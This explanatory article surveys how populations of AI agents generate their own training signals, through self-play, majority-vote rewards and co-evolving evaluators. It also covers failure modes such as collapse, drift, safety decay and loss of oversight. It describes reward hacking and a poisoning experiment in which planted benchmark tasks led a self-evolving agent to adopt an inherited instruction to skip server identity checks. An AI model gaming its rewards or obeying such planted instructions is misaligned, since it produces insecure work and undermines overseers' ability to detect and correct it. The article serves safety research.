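# Safety risks when populations of AI agents produce their own training signals

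## How agents come to produce their own training signals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving each of its attempts at a task a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The rule the program uses to choose its next action based on its current input is called the policy. In a large language model, which writes text one fragment at a time, the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every possible next fragment, and training shifts those probabilities.

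Suppose a model is learning school mathematics. It writes sixteen solutions to one problem, a script scores each final answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and the training algorithm makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely. People wrote the problem, the answer key, and the script. Tasks with no answer key, such as drafting a letter, require more human work. The usual method for these tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, engineers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which response people will prefer, and the first model trains on those predictions.

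Tasks, labels, scores and rewards are training signals because they influence which behaviour a learning system repeats. The outer objective is the goal the designers want the whole process to serve, whether or not anything in the loop measures it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for developers to take people out of this loop. Human labels cost too much at the scale that training now needs, and reliable answers become hard to get from anyone as models reach or pass expert level in a field. When the system supplies its own reward, the algorithm stays the same but the information comes from a different source. An intrinsic reward comes only from the model's own outputs, so it can't contradict the model the way an answer key can. The paper shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, training on intrinsic rewards sharpens preferences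 the model already had. A grounded reward depends on an anchor, which is an outside reference that the agents cannot alter, such as human labels or a proof checker.

### Degrees of closure

Training loops can be closed to different degrees. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) divides each cycle into picking goals, giving feedback and writing the update. For each part, Jiang records whether it comes from a person while the loop runs, something people fixed beforehand, the environment or the agent. A slightly finer division gives five parts of the cycle that a system can take over.

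Agents can generate the tasks they train on. In Absolute Zero, one language model acts as both the proposer, which invents programming problems, and the solver, which attempts them. This is called self-play because the system learns from tasks or opponents it supplies itself. People still provide the software that checks the answers by running the code.

A model can also produce the answers it is trained on. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has a model answer an unlabelled question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. People still choose the questions and write the rule for when two answers count as the same.

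Voting fails for tasks such as essay writing, where good answers all differ, so some systems also generate the scores. Multi-Agent Evolve gives one language model a third role as a judge that grades the output of the other two roles. People still write the instructions that define each role. A judge is one kind of evaluator, meaning any program or model that scores outputs.

The system can also produce its own evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that evolves new evaluators alongside its agents and periodically promotes a better one. People still provide fixed scoring software and a fixed, held-out set of labels, including human grades. The system uses these labels to filter which changes it accepts.

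Finally, agents can rewrite their own update procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent's code and its own. A self-evolving agent is any agent that changes its own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience, and this program is one in a strong sense. Even so, in the main experiments people set the tasks, the evaluation method and the rule for choosing which variants to develop further. The underlying language model stayed frozen, and the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without general network access.

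This order does not rank the methods by danger. Hyperagents is at the far end, yet a human-made benchmark scores every variant, while TTRL is near the beginning and its reward has no outside content. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a more useful criterion, under which a loop is closed to the extent that its targets, evaluators and evidence come from one family of models with no independent signal of correctness. By this criterion, a program that learns to prove theorems without human examples can still be open, because the proof checker accepts or rejects each proof independently of the program.

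Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, rank training signals with proof checkers first, then tests and other code execution, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. They report that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call it a qualitative pattern and did not measure it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed describe loops in which the signal is automatic but a person audits the outcome. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, likewise treat evolution without any human intervention as an aspiration. Both surveys describe published research, so they cover what leading companies run internally only to the extent that those companies choose to publish it.

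### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward almost always measures a proxy that is easier to measure than the outer objective. For example, it may measure whether answers match a key rather than whether the model understands mathematics, or a predicted preference rather than how useful a reply is. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) express the gap between objective and proxy as the true value of an output minus its proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that raise the proxy while the true value falls.

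According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Engineers build an evaluator from ordinary outputs, for which high scores and real quality go together. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, on which nobody has tested the evaluator and high scores no longer reliably indicate quality. This can happen without any intention to cheat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the standard demonstration, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They found that as a model trains harder against a learned reward model, the reward can keep climbing while quality, as scored by a stronger reference evaluator, levels off and then declines. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a strict definition of a safe proxy from Skalse and colleagues: a proxy is unhackable if raising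 the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

A small example shows how a self-made reward fails that condition. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but a model answers 15 in half of its attempts, 12 in 40% and something else in the remaining 10%. There is no answer key, so, as in TTRL, the model answers many times and its most common answer, 15, becomes the label. Every attempt that matches the label earns a reward of 1. By the formula that He and colleagues derive, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, which depends on how tightly training ties the model to its previous policy. If that constant is 2, three updates raise the odds of answering 15 from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, and the probabilities of the other answers, including the correct one, shrink in proportion.

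| Round | Average reward (share answering 15) | Correct (share answering 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 89% | 9% |

Anyone watching only the reward would think the model was improving. Real training would move the model only part of this distance each round, so the figures would change more slowly, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the favoured answer tends to 1 under this kind of reward, whether or not the answer is right. The same arithmetic explains why the method often works. If the model had started with 12 at 50% and 15 at 40%, three rounds would have raised its accuracy from 50% to 89%.

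The result of majority-vote training across a set of questions depends on how often the model's most common answer is correct, and for how long that remains so. He et al. trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by majority vote and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers. On three mathematics benchmarks, the majority-vote model at first matched or beat the other. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the fall, but even the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 training steps.

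*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a similar comparison on a larger model of the same family. Accuracy on the training problems was statistically indistinguishable between the two rewards through step 15. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that a run of a few dozen steps could look healthy under a reward that fails later.

### A fixed proxy and a moving one

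Suppose an answer key does exist for the question above, but a misprint makes it list 15. Training on this key produces exactly the same table. The two failures are still different in kind, and the rest of the subject depends on that difference.

The misprint is a fixed proxy that one learner exploits. A reader who finds it can correct it, and scores of 50% at the start and 89% in the third round both measure agreement with the same key. The vote is a moving proxy because the learner's own behaviour determines what counts as correct, so there is no misprint to find, and a score of 89% measures only how far the model agrees with itself. The label was 15 only because the model happened to favour 15. If the first few samples had tipped towards 12, training would have reinforced 12 instead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) analyses this as a race between the leading answers and finds that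 the outcome is random even when each training step is small.

Jiang proposes measuring an evaluator's quality by the share of pairs of attempts at the same task, excluding ties, that it ranks correctly. At one half, its rankings carry no information, and below one half, training works against the real goal. In the example the share is zero, since 15 beats 12 in every vote. A frozen evaluator can also become less accurate as the learner's outputs grow stranger. But when the evaluator is built from the learner, both change at once, and an observer can no longer tell which change raised the score.

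With several agents, the movement is even harder to follow. A population here means a group of agents, or of variants or roles of one model, whose results affect one another's training or selection. Proposers adapt to what solvers can do, judges adapt to the answers they see, and solvers adapt to both. This mutual adaptation is called co-evolution. Wang and colleagues argue that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often stabilise a shared blind spot instead of removing it. The result can be drift, in which behaviour gradually moves away from the outer objective over successive updates, none of which looks wrong on its own.

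However, a proxy that changes during training is not always worse than a fixed one. Iacob and colleagues argue that a fixed evaluator limits improvement when a task has no benchmark, when evaluation is slow or uninformative, and when a benchmark saturates or becomes open to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues cite work in which repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduced over-optimisation, but only with certain choices of update and data. The benefit seems to depend on whether the changes reflect new evidence from outside the loop or only the preferences already in it.

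### Collapse, safety decay and loss of control

Three separate things can go wrong in such a system, and evidence about one reveals little about the others. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the questions of whether improvement is genuine, whether constraints on behaviour survive it and whether human oversight remains effective.

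Collapse is a failure of learning in which the system gets worse at its task, or stops improving because its tasks or answers have lost their variety. The voting model at 1,000 steps is an example. Collapse is a nuisance for developers, but an ordinary test on held-out problems exposes it, and few people would deploy a collapsed system.

An agent can become less safe while it gets better at its task. A coding agent, for example, may solve more problems every week while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests or skip security checks. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even benign additional training can weaken a model's safety. Mathematics and coding scores do not measure this change, so someone has to test for it separately and repeatedly.

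Loss of control depends on whether people outside the loop can still notice a bad change and reverse it. Noticing one requires a second measurement because, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the proxy shows improvement by construction and so cannot reveal reward hacking on its own. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) therefore calls for independent evaluators that play no part in training. Chen and colleagues describe an automated system, A-Evolve-Training, that ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks with no person in the loop. Partway through, it used an external score to detect a problem: its development score was reaching record highs while the external score stood still. It then changed its search to treat the misleading score as a warning.

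Attempts to reverse a harmful change can fail even after people have found its cause. In an experiment on Hyperagents that Pu and colleagues recount, Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the benchmark that led the meta agent to add a standing instruction to skip checking a web server's identity. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, and further evolution on a clean benchmark did not fix this. Removing a bad signal may therefore leave its effects in place, though the experiment does not show how often this would happen without deliberate poisoning. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on blocking harmful changes at the point of entry, but little on repairing an agent's descendants or on whether a repair holds once the agent starts adapting again.

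## Evolved rewards and co-evolution before language models

Computer scientists built programs that produced their own rewards decades before anyone trained language models this way. Around 1990, David Ackley and Michael Littman at Bellcore wanted to know how little feedback a learning system could manage with. The journalist Kevin Kelly recounts in his book *Out of Control* that Ackley was looking for the least informative teacher possible and settled on death. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) tested the idea in a simulated world where natural selection was the only outside feedback.

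### Goals that agents inherit

The world is a grid containing plants to eat, predators, trees to hide in and walls. Each agent has two small neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The evaluation network takes in what the agent senses and gives one number for how good the situation is. Its weights stay the same for the agent's whole life. The action network chooses where to move, and its weights change as the agent learns. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe what happens at each time step:

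1. The evaluation network scores the agent's current situation.
2. The program compares this score with the one from the step before. The change is the agent's reward.
3. If the score rose, the learning algorithm adjusts the action network to make the last move more likely in similar situations. If the score fell, it makes that move less likely.
4. The adjusted action network picks the next move, one square in any of four directions.

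If an agent's evaluation network outputs 0.4 when a plant is three squares away and 0.6 when the plant is adjacent, walking to the plant earns a reward of 0.2, and the agent learns to approach plants. An agent born with the opposite preference would earn the same 0.2 for walking away, so it would learn to avoid plants just as efficiently and would starve.

Agents can starve or be killed by predators, and those that store enough energy reproduce. Offspring inherit the parent's evaluation weights and the starting weights of its action network, with random mutations, but nothing the parent learned during its life. People set the rules of the world, including how much energy a plant provides and how much an agent needs to reproduce, but no person scores the agents or tells them that food is good.

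Ackley and Littman compared populations by how long they lasted before dying out. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone did far worse. The original paper gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. The populations ranked in the same order. Those with both survived for 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone for 1,015, and those with evolution alone for 837, slightly less than the 864 steps of agents that moved at random.

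So evolution added only about 6% to what learning achieved, although it had little time to work in 2,000 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo made a larger difference by changing the design. When they replaced the neural networks with short lists of weighted if-then rules, average survival with both evolution and learning rose to 1,277 steps.

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit, and it prospered for a while before it died out. In long runs, the inherited goals changed in a way that the agents' behaviour didn't reveal. Early on, the genes that made nearness to food score highly were much the same across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman explained this by the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals once had to learn gradually becomes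 inborn. At first, an agent without the right goal never learned to approach food. Once the evolved starting weights made agents approach food from birth, a mutation in the goal did them little harm.

The population therefore kept behaving well while selection stopped maintaining the goal that had produced the behaviour. If the inborn behaviour later stopped working, some agents would have to relearn it from an evaluation network that no longer rated food highly. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

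Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) point out that learning can also, in principle, counteract evolution, because agents that can learn to prefer or avoid any action, including mating, may learn not to reproduce. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue more generally that an innate system for evaluating actions has to evolve together with the behaviours it evaluates.

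Goals set by people were not reliably better than evolved ones. Kelly describes how Ackley edited the genes of some well-evolved creatures so that they could use resources the others had missed. Individually, the edited creatures scored higher than any before them, but their population stayed smaller than naturally evolved populations, and Ackley doubted that it would last more than 300 generations. Individual fitness was a poor proxy for the population's survival. This is an anecdote without published figures, but it shows why Ackley was interested in leaving the goals to evolution.

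### Capture the Flag

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later used evolved rewards on a much larger scale, with an outer objective that people had chosen. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to base.

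A win or a loss is a single piece of information about thousands of actions, and an agent trained on that alone learned nothing. The game does record smaller events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own table that assigned a reward to each of 13 such events, and evolution adjusted the tables. Training thus had two levels:

- Within its games, each agent learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the rewards in its own table.
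- Across the population, selection favoured the tables and learning settings whose agents won more matches.

The second level used population-based training. At intervals, the program took an agent, sampled another, and estimated the probability that a team made up of the first would beat a team made up of the second. If the estimate was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

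The loser copied a trained policy, so it inherited what the winner had learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. Offspring in Ackley and Littman's first world could not inherit learning this way, but Kelly reports that Ackley and Littman also tried Lamarckian inheritance, on about a million simulated individuals, and found solutions almost twice as good as those from ordinary evolution. Lamarckian inheritance lets good discoveries spread quickly, and presumably bad habits that win matches spread just as fast.

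The reward tables changed over 450,000 games. Early in training, the agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base. On maps that neither side had seen, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. Agents trained on the game's standard points, without evolved rewards, levelled off below strong human players.

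An agent that rewarded itself only for touching flags might have earned a high internal score, but it would have lost matches and soon copied a better agent. People fixed the rules, the list of 13 events and the outer objective of winning, so no agent could make losing count as success. But agents met only one another during training, so winning became harder or easier as the rest of the population changed.

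The estimates of winning probability had the same limitation. They came from Elo, a rating system devised for chess, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every agent's rating would change no prediction. To make ratings comparable, Jaderberg and colleagues usually fixed the rating of one of the game's scripted bots at 1,000 points. That bot never learned, so a rise relative to it meant that the agents had become better at beating an unchanging opponent.

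### Why a rising score can mislead

*Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* notes that scoring players against one another removes the paradox of needing an expert player to evolve one, and that players can't over-adapt to a single static expert because every test is different. TD-Gammon had made this approach famous by learning backgammon to a very high standard through playing against itself. But *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* attributes that success to the dynamics of backgammon and the co-evolutionary training set-up rather than to the learning algorithm. If that is right, the same method may fail in a game with different dynamics.

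A relative score depends on both a player's ability and its rivals'. If two populations improve at the same rate, each keeps winning half its matches and the score stays flat. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. The score would also stay flat if both populations stood still or got worse at the same rate.

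Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied such problems with three simple games played with numbers. They distinguished a player's perceived performance, how well it does against its current rivals, from its performance on an external measure, and the two can diverge in several ways.

**Cycling** occurs when a population returns to strategies it has already abandoned, although every step looks like an improvement. It can happen when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. For example, suppose three-sided die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7, and the higher roll wins. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairs of rolls. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* lists a match-up scheme in which each new champion only has to beat the previous one. Under that scheme, C can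 replace A, B can replace C, and A can then replace B.

| Generation | Champion | Win rate against previous champion | Average roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 5 |
| 2 | C | 56% | 5 |
| 3 | B | 56% | 5 |
| 4 | A | 56% | 5 |

Every champion wins its qualifying match, but after three replacements the population is back where it began. A 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 39 points on the Elo scale. Over 30 generations, those leads add up to more than 1,100 points of apparent progress, but the last champion's average roll, the external measure here, is still 5.

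**Disengagement** occurs when one side becomes so much stronger than the other that the scores no longer separate good players from bad ones. Suppose four solvers face four problems, each set by a different proposer, and a solver can solve every problem whose difficulty is no higher than its skill. Each solver's score is the share of problems it solves. Each proposer's score is the share of solvers that fail its problem, so evolution favours harder problems.

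| Round | Solvers' skill | Problems' difficulty | Solvers' scores | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0% for all | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0% for all | 3.0 |

In round 1 the best solvers score higher than the rest, and selection raises the average skill. By round 2 the problems have become too hard for everyone. A solver with skill 5 now scores zero, the same as one with skill 4, so selection among solvers is random, and random mutations gradually erode the skill they had gained. Their scores stay at zero throughout the decline. The proposers all have perfect scores, so selection among them is random too. Self-play between language models can stall in a similar way.

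One remedy is to stop giving the highest reward for total victory. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock encouraged moderation in one of two co-evolving populations, the "parasites", and their results suggest that this prevents disengagement by keeping relative scores varied. In the example, proposers might earn most for a problem that three quarters of the solvers fail. The problem of difficulty 5 would then have earned the most in round 1, and an unsolvable one would have earned less. Jaderberg and colleagues addressed the same risk by pairing agents of similar skill, so that the result of each game was uncertain enough to learn from.

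**Overspecialisation** occurs when players become very good at whatever their current rivals test and remain weak at everything else. Watson and Pollack point out that ability often has several dimensions, which alone can make co-evolution fail. If nobody in a chess population reaches an endgame, the players have no reason to learn endgames, and their win rates would not reveal the gap.

The Capture the Flag agents seem to have had a weakness of this kind. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for ways to beat a pair of trained agents, which no longer learned during the test. After six hours on one complex map that the agents had never trained on, the testers were winning consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. When the map changed every game, as in training, the testers found no reliable strategy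 and won only 25% of games. The agents were therefore generally skilled, but they had fixed habits that their training partners had not exploited enough for training to remove them.

### Archives and tests across generations

Researchers developed two main ways to test whether a co-evolving population is making progress. One is an archive of past opponents, often called a hall of fame. The program saves the best player of each generation and tests new players against a sample of the saved ones as well as their current rivals.

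An archive shows the cycle in the dice example. When die A returns in generation 4, it wins 56% of its games against B, 44% against C and, counting ties as half, 50% against its earlier self. Its average is therefore 50%, as are the averages of the other two dice. No champion is better than the archive as a whole, so the apparent progress was not real. An archive also shows the decline in the second example. On the saved problems from round 1, the solvers of round 2 would score 88% on average and those of round 10 only 50%. If the saved problems count towards selection, they also restore the differences between solvers that selection needs.

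Archives become less informative as players improve. Solvers with skills of 6 and 9 would both score 100% on the problems from round 1. The archive also grows with every generation, so in practice each new player faces only a sample of it and may miss an old opponent that would have beaten it.

The other method is to play every saved generation against every other and arrange the results in a grid. Researchers usually do this after the run, so the results don't influence training. If a population is making steady progress, each generation beats all earlier ones and loses to all later ones, even if its score against its contemporaries never changes. Researchers can therefore use the grid to distinguish the Red Queen effect from stagnation, which they can't do with the ordinary scores. A cycle produces repeating bands of wins and losses.

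Matches against later generations can show whether new problems are harder in general, which matches against an archive of past opponents can't. Suppose the latest proposers defeat all the current solvers, but solvers from twenty generations earlier handle their problems easily. Those problems exploit a weakness that the current solvers recently acquired, or the loss of a skill. This test only works in hindsight because the later opponents have to exist first, so it can't detect the loss as it begins.

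Both methods are also limited because every player in the archive came from the same loop as the current agents. The archive doesn't change as those agents learn, so it is a steadier comparison than a score against current rivals. But it contains no independent information about what the designers wanted, so it isn't a full anchor. A population could beat all its ancestors at a game that had drifted away from the intended one, and the grid would still show uninterrupted progress.

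An agent could share a weakness with all its ancestors. The testers who beat the Capture the Flag agents relied on studying routes and talking to each other, and the agents could not communicate outside the game. A hall of fame of earlier agents would probably not have exposed the weakness these testers found.

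## When one model sets the tasks and another solves them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model as both proposer and solver, without puzzles written by people. As in earlier co-evolving populations, the proposer may set tasks the solver can't do, or both may become skilled at something nobody wanted. Absolute Zero's reward formula addresses the first risk, and a Python interpreter supplies the correct answers by running the programs, but neither measures whether a puzzle is worth solving.

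### The Absolute Zero loop

Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it looks for an input that makes the program produce a given output. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it writes a program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. Further pairs, which it hasn't seen, test the program.

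Zhao and colleagues supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model wrote an initial pool of tasks. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The proposer sees some earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different. For induction, it takes a program from the pool and writes new inputs and a description.
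2. Python runs the program. A gate, which is a filter on what enters the training pool, admits the task if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of banned software packages and gives the same output twice. That output becomes the reference answer.
3. The solver attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. The training algorithm rewards both roles and updates the one model that plays them.

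If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed, the two rewards are:

- **Solver:** 1 if the answer matches the reference, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Proposer:** 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

Penalties then replace some of these values. A wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5, and a badly formatted response scores −1. For the proposer, a task that fails the gate counts as badly formatted.

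Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each task. A task it solves once earns the proposer a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. An impossible task earns nothing, so the proposer has no incentive to defeat the solver completely, which would cause disengagement. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task whose answer the solver can only guess would earn a high reward if one guess in eight succeeds.

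The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on code. Larger models gained more, with the 3, 7 and 14 billion weight versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

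Training the proposer contributed little to this. In a test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues got an average score of 45.4 when they rewarded only the solver, compared with 46.8 when they rewarded both. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison on the coding model. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised the coding score by 1.9 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.3, though the solver-only figure comes from a single run.

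People still chose the starting model, the three kinds of task, the reward formulas and the list of banned packages, and the Python interpreter checks the tasks and answers. Zhao and colleagues noticed alarming passages in the reasoning of a version built on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that such systems still need oversight, and later researchers followed up on that concern by testing the safety of Absolute Zero models.

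### Training without the gate

Most attempts to stabilise self-play have adjusted the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Cisco Research, tested whether the gate matters more. They used a loop like Absolute Zero's on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and kept only the deduction task. They then varied three things:

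- **The gate** was either on, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or off, admitting every response that the software could parse.
- **The solver's reward** was either grounded, comparing each answer with Python's output, or intrinsic, measuring how far the solver's attempts agreed with one another.
- **The proposer's reward** was one minus the solver's success rate. The grounded version measured success against Python's output, and the intrinsic version measured it against an answer that the proposer itself claimed was right.

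The researchers ran each configuration on coding and on a matching task in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Its expressions can't print text, use random numbers or return different values between runs. The starting model had no earlier experience with the language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
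| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Starting model* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

On coding, the outcome depended on the gate. All three runs with the gate improved greatly on the starting model, including the one in which neither role's reward used the true answer. All four runs without it ended close to zero, including the one in which both roles' rewards used the true answer. The same split appeared on two other kinds of coding test, predicting inputs and writing code.

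Surprisingly, a solver can lose nearly all its ability even when its rewards are truthful. For example, a program might collect some words in a Python set and join them into one string. Python may order the set differently each time the program runs, so the solver can't work out which string became the reference answer. Decimal rounding and side effects cause similar problems. Such programs also earn the proposer high rewards, because the solver keeps failing them. Without a gate to exclude them, they filled the training pool, and the solver's reward no longer reflected its skill.

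This is a better explanation for why the solver stopped learning than for why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost nothing. Presumably the updates continued but no longer had much to do with correctness, so they eroded the solver's skill.

The twin task supports this account. Its language cannot produce an ambiguous output, and the two grounded solvers stayed near the starting accuracy on it without a gate. The test used 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. This makes 0.50 and 0.58 hard to distinguish from 0.53, and 0.58 hard to distinguish from the 0.60 to 0.63 that the gated runs reached. The fall to 0.18 with two intrinsic rewards is far too large to be due to chance.

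Even when the gate is on, some programs with random output pass it. A program that prints the result of a coin toss gives the same output on both runs half the time, and one with ten equally likely outputs passes one time in ten. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computing time. More runs would catch more of these programs, but wouldn't show whether the solver learns anything from a program.

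### When every attempt agrees on a wrong answer

The intrinsic solvers failed on both tasks, but in a different way. In each group of 16 attempts at a task, if *k* attempts give the same answer, each of them earns *k*/16, so a unique answer earns 1/16. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between this reward and the solver's real accuracy. The table shows this reward and the accuracy for some possible groups.

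| The 16 attempts | Average reward | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct, 6 different wrong answers | 0.41 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| 4 correct, 12 with the same wrong answer | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 16 with the same wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sixteen identical wrong answers earn the maximum reward, as much as sixteen correct ones and far more than a mostly correct group with scattered errors. The solver also can't easily leave this state, because the training algorithm compares each attempt with its group's average and gives no learning signal when all 16 rewards are equal. In the coding runs without a gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps.

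Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad tasks earned high rewards and so had more influence, because agreement is easiest to reach on tasks with no clear answer. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the intrinsic solvers also declined on the twin task. An ungated pool for that task could still contain expressions with no value, such as a division by zero. An intrinsic solver earns full reward for agreeing on an answer to these, while a grounded solver earns nothing whatever it answers.

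With the gate on, the same agreement reward brought coding accuracy to 0.67. The gate ensures that each task has an answer, without revealing it to the solver, and agreement then seems to favour that answer often enough. But the gated runs lasted at most 700 steps, and the most stable voting runs of He and colleagues collapsed only after more than 700, so the experiment doesn't show that a gate keeps an agreement reward safe indefinitely.

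Among the ungated coding runs with an intrinsic solver, the run with a grounded proposer, which has access to the truth, collapsed in fewer steps than the run with an intrinsic proposer, though both ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and attribute it to the grounded proposer's concentration on clean, well-structured programs. On such programs the solver's attempts easily settle on one answer, and the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is true. The proposer doesn't correct wrong answers either, because its own reward is highest when the solver is always wrong.

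The experiment showed the faster collapse but didn't separately test the explanation for it, which remains an interpretation. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, well above the 0.18 reached with the intrinsic proposer, so the paradox may not hold outside coding. With the gate on, a grounded proposer and an intrinsic solver did well on both tasks. Truthful information in one part of the loop therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the other parts.

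### A gate that leaks

Few real filters are perfect, so Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failed programs through in runs where both roles received intrinsic rewards. With a 5% leak, one in twenty failed programs enters the pool, along with every valid program. The share of bad tasks therefore depends on how many programs fail. If 90% fail, a 5% leak lets in 4.5 bad tasks for every 10 good ones, so nearly a third of the new tasks are bad.

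At a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but validation accuracy, measured on separate test tasks of the same kind, fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

A broader validation score, which averaged in other, easier tasks, didn't show even this collapse. At a 40% leak it was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak. A developer watching only this average would have missed the loss of the model's main skill. The gap on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the true answers, which a loop with purely intrinsic rewards doesn't use.

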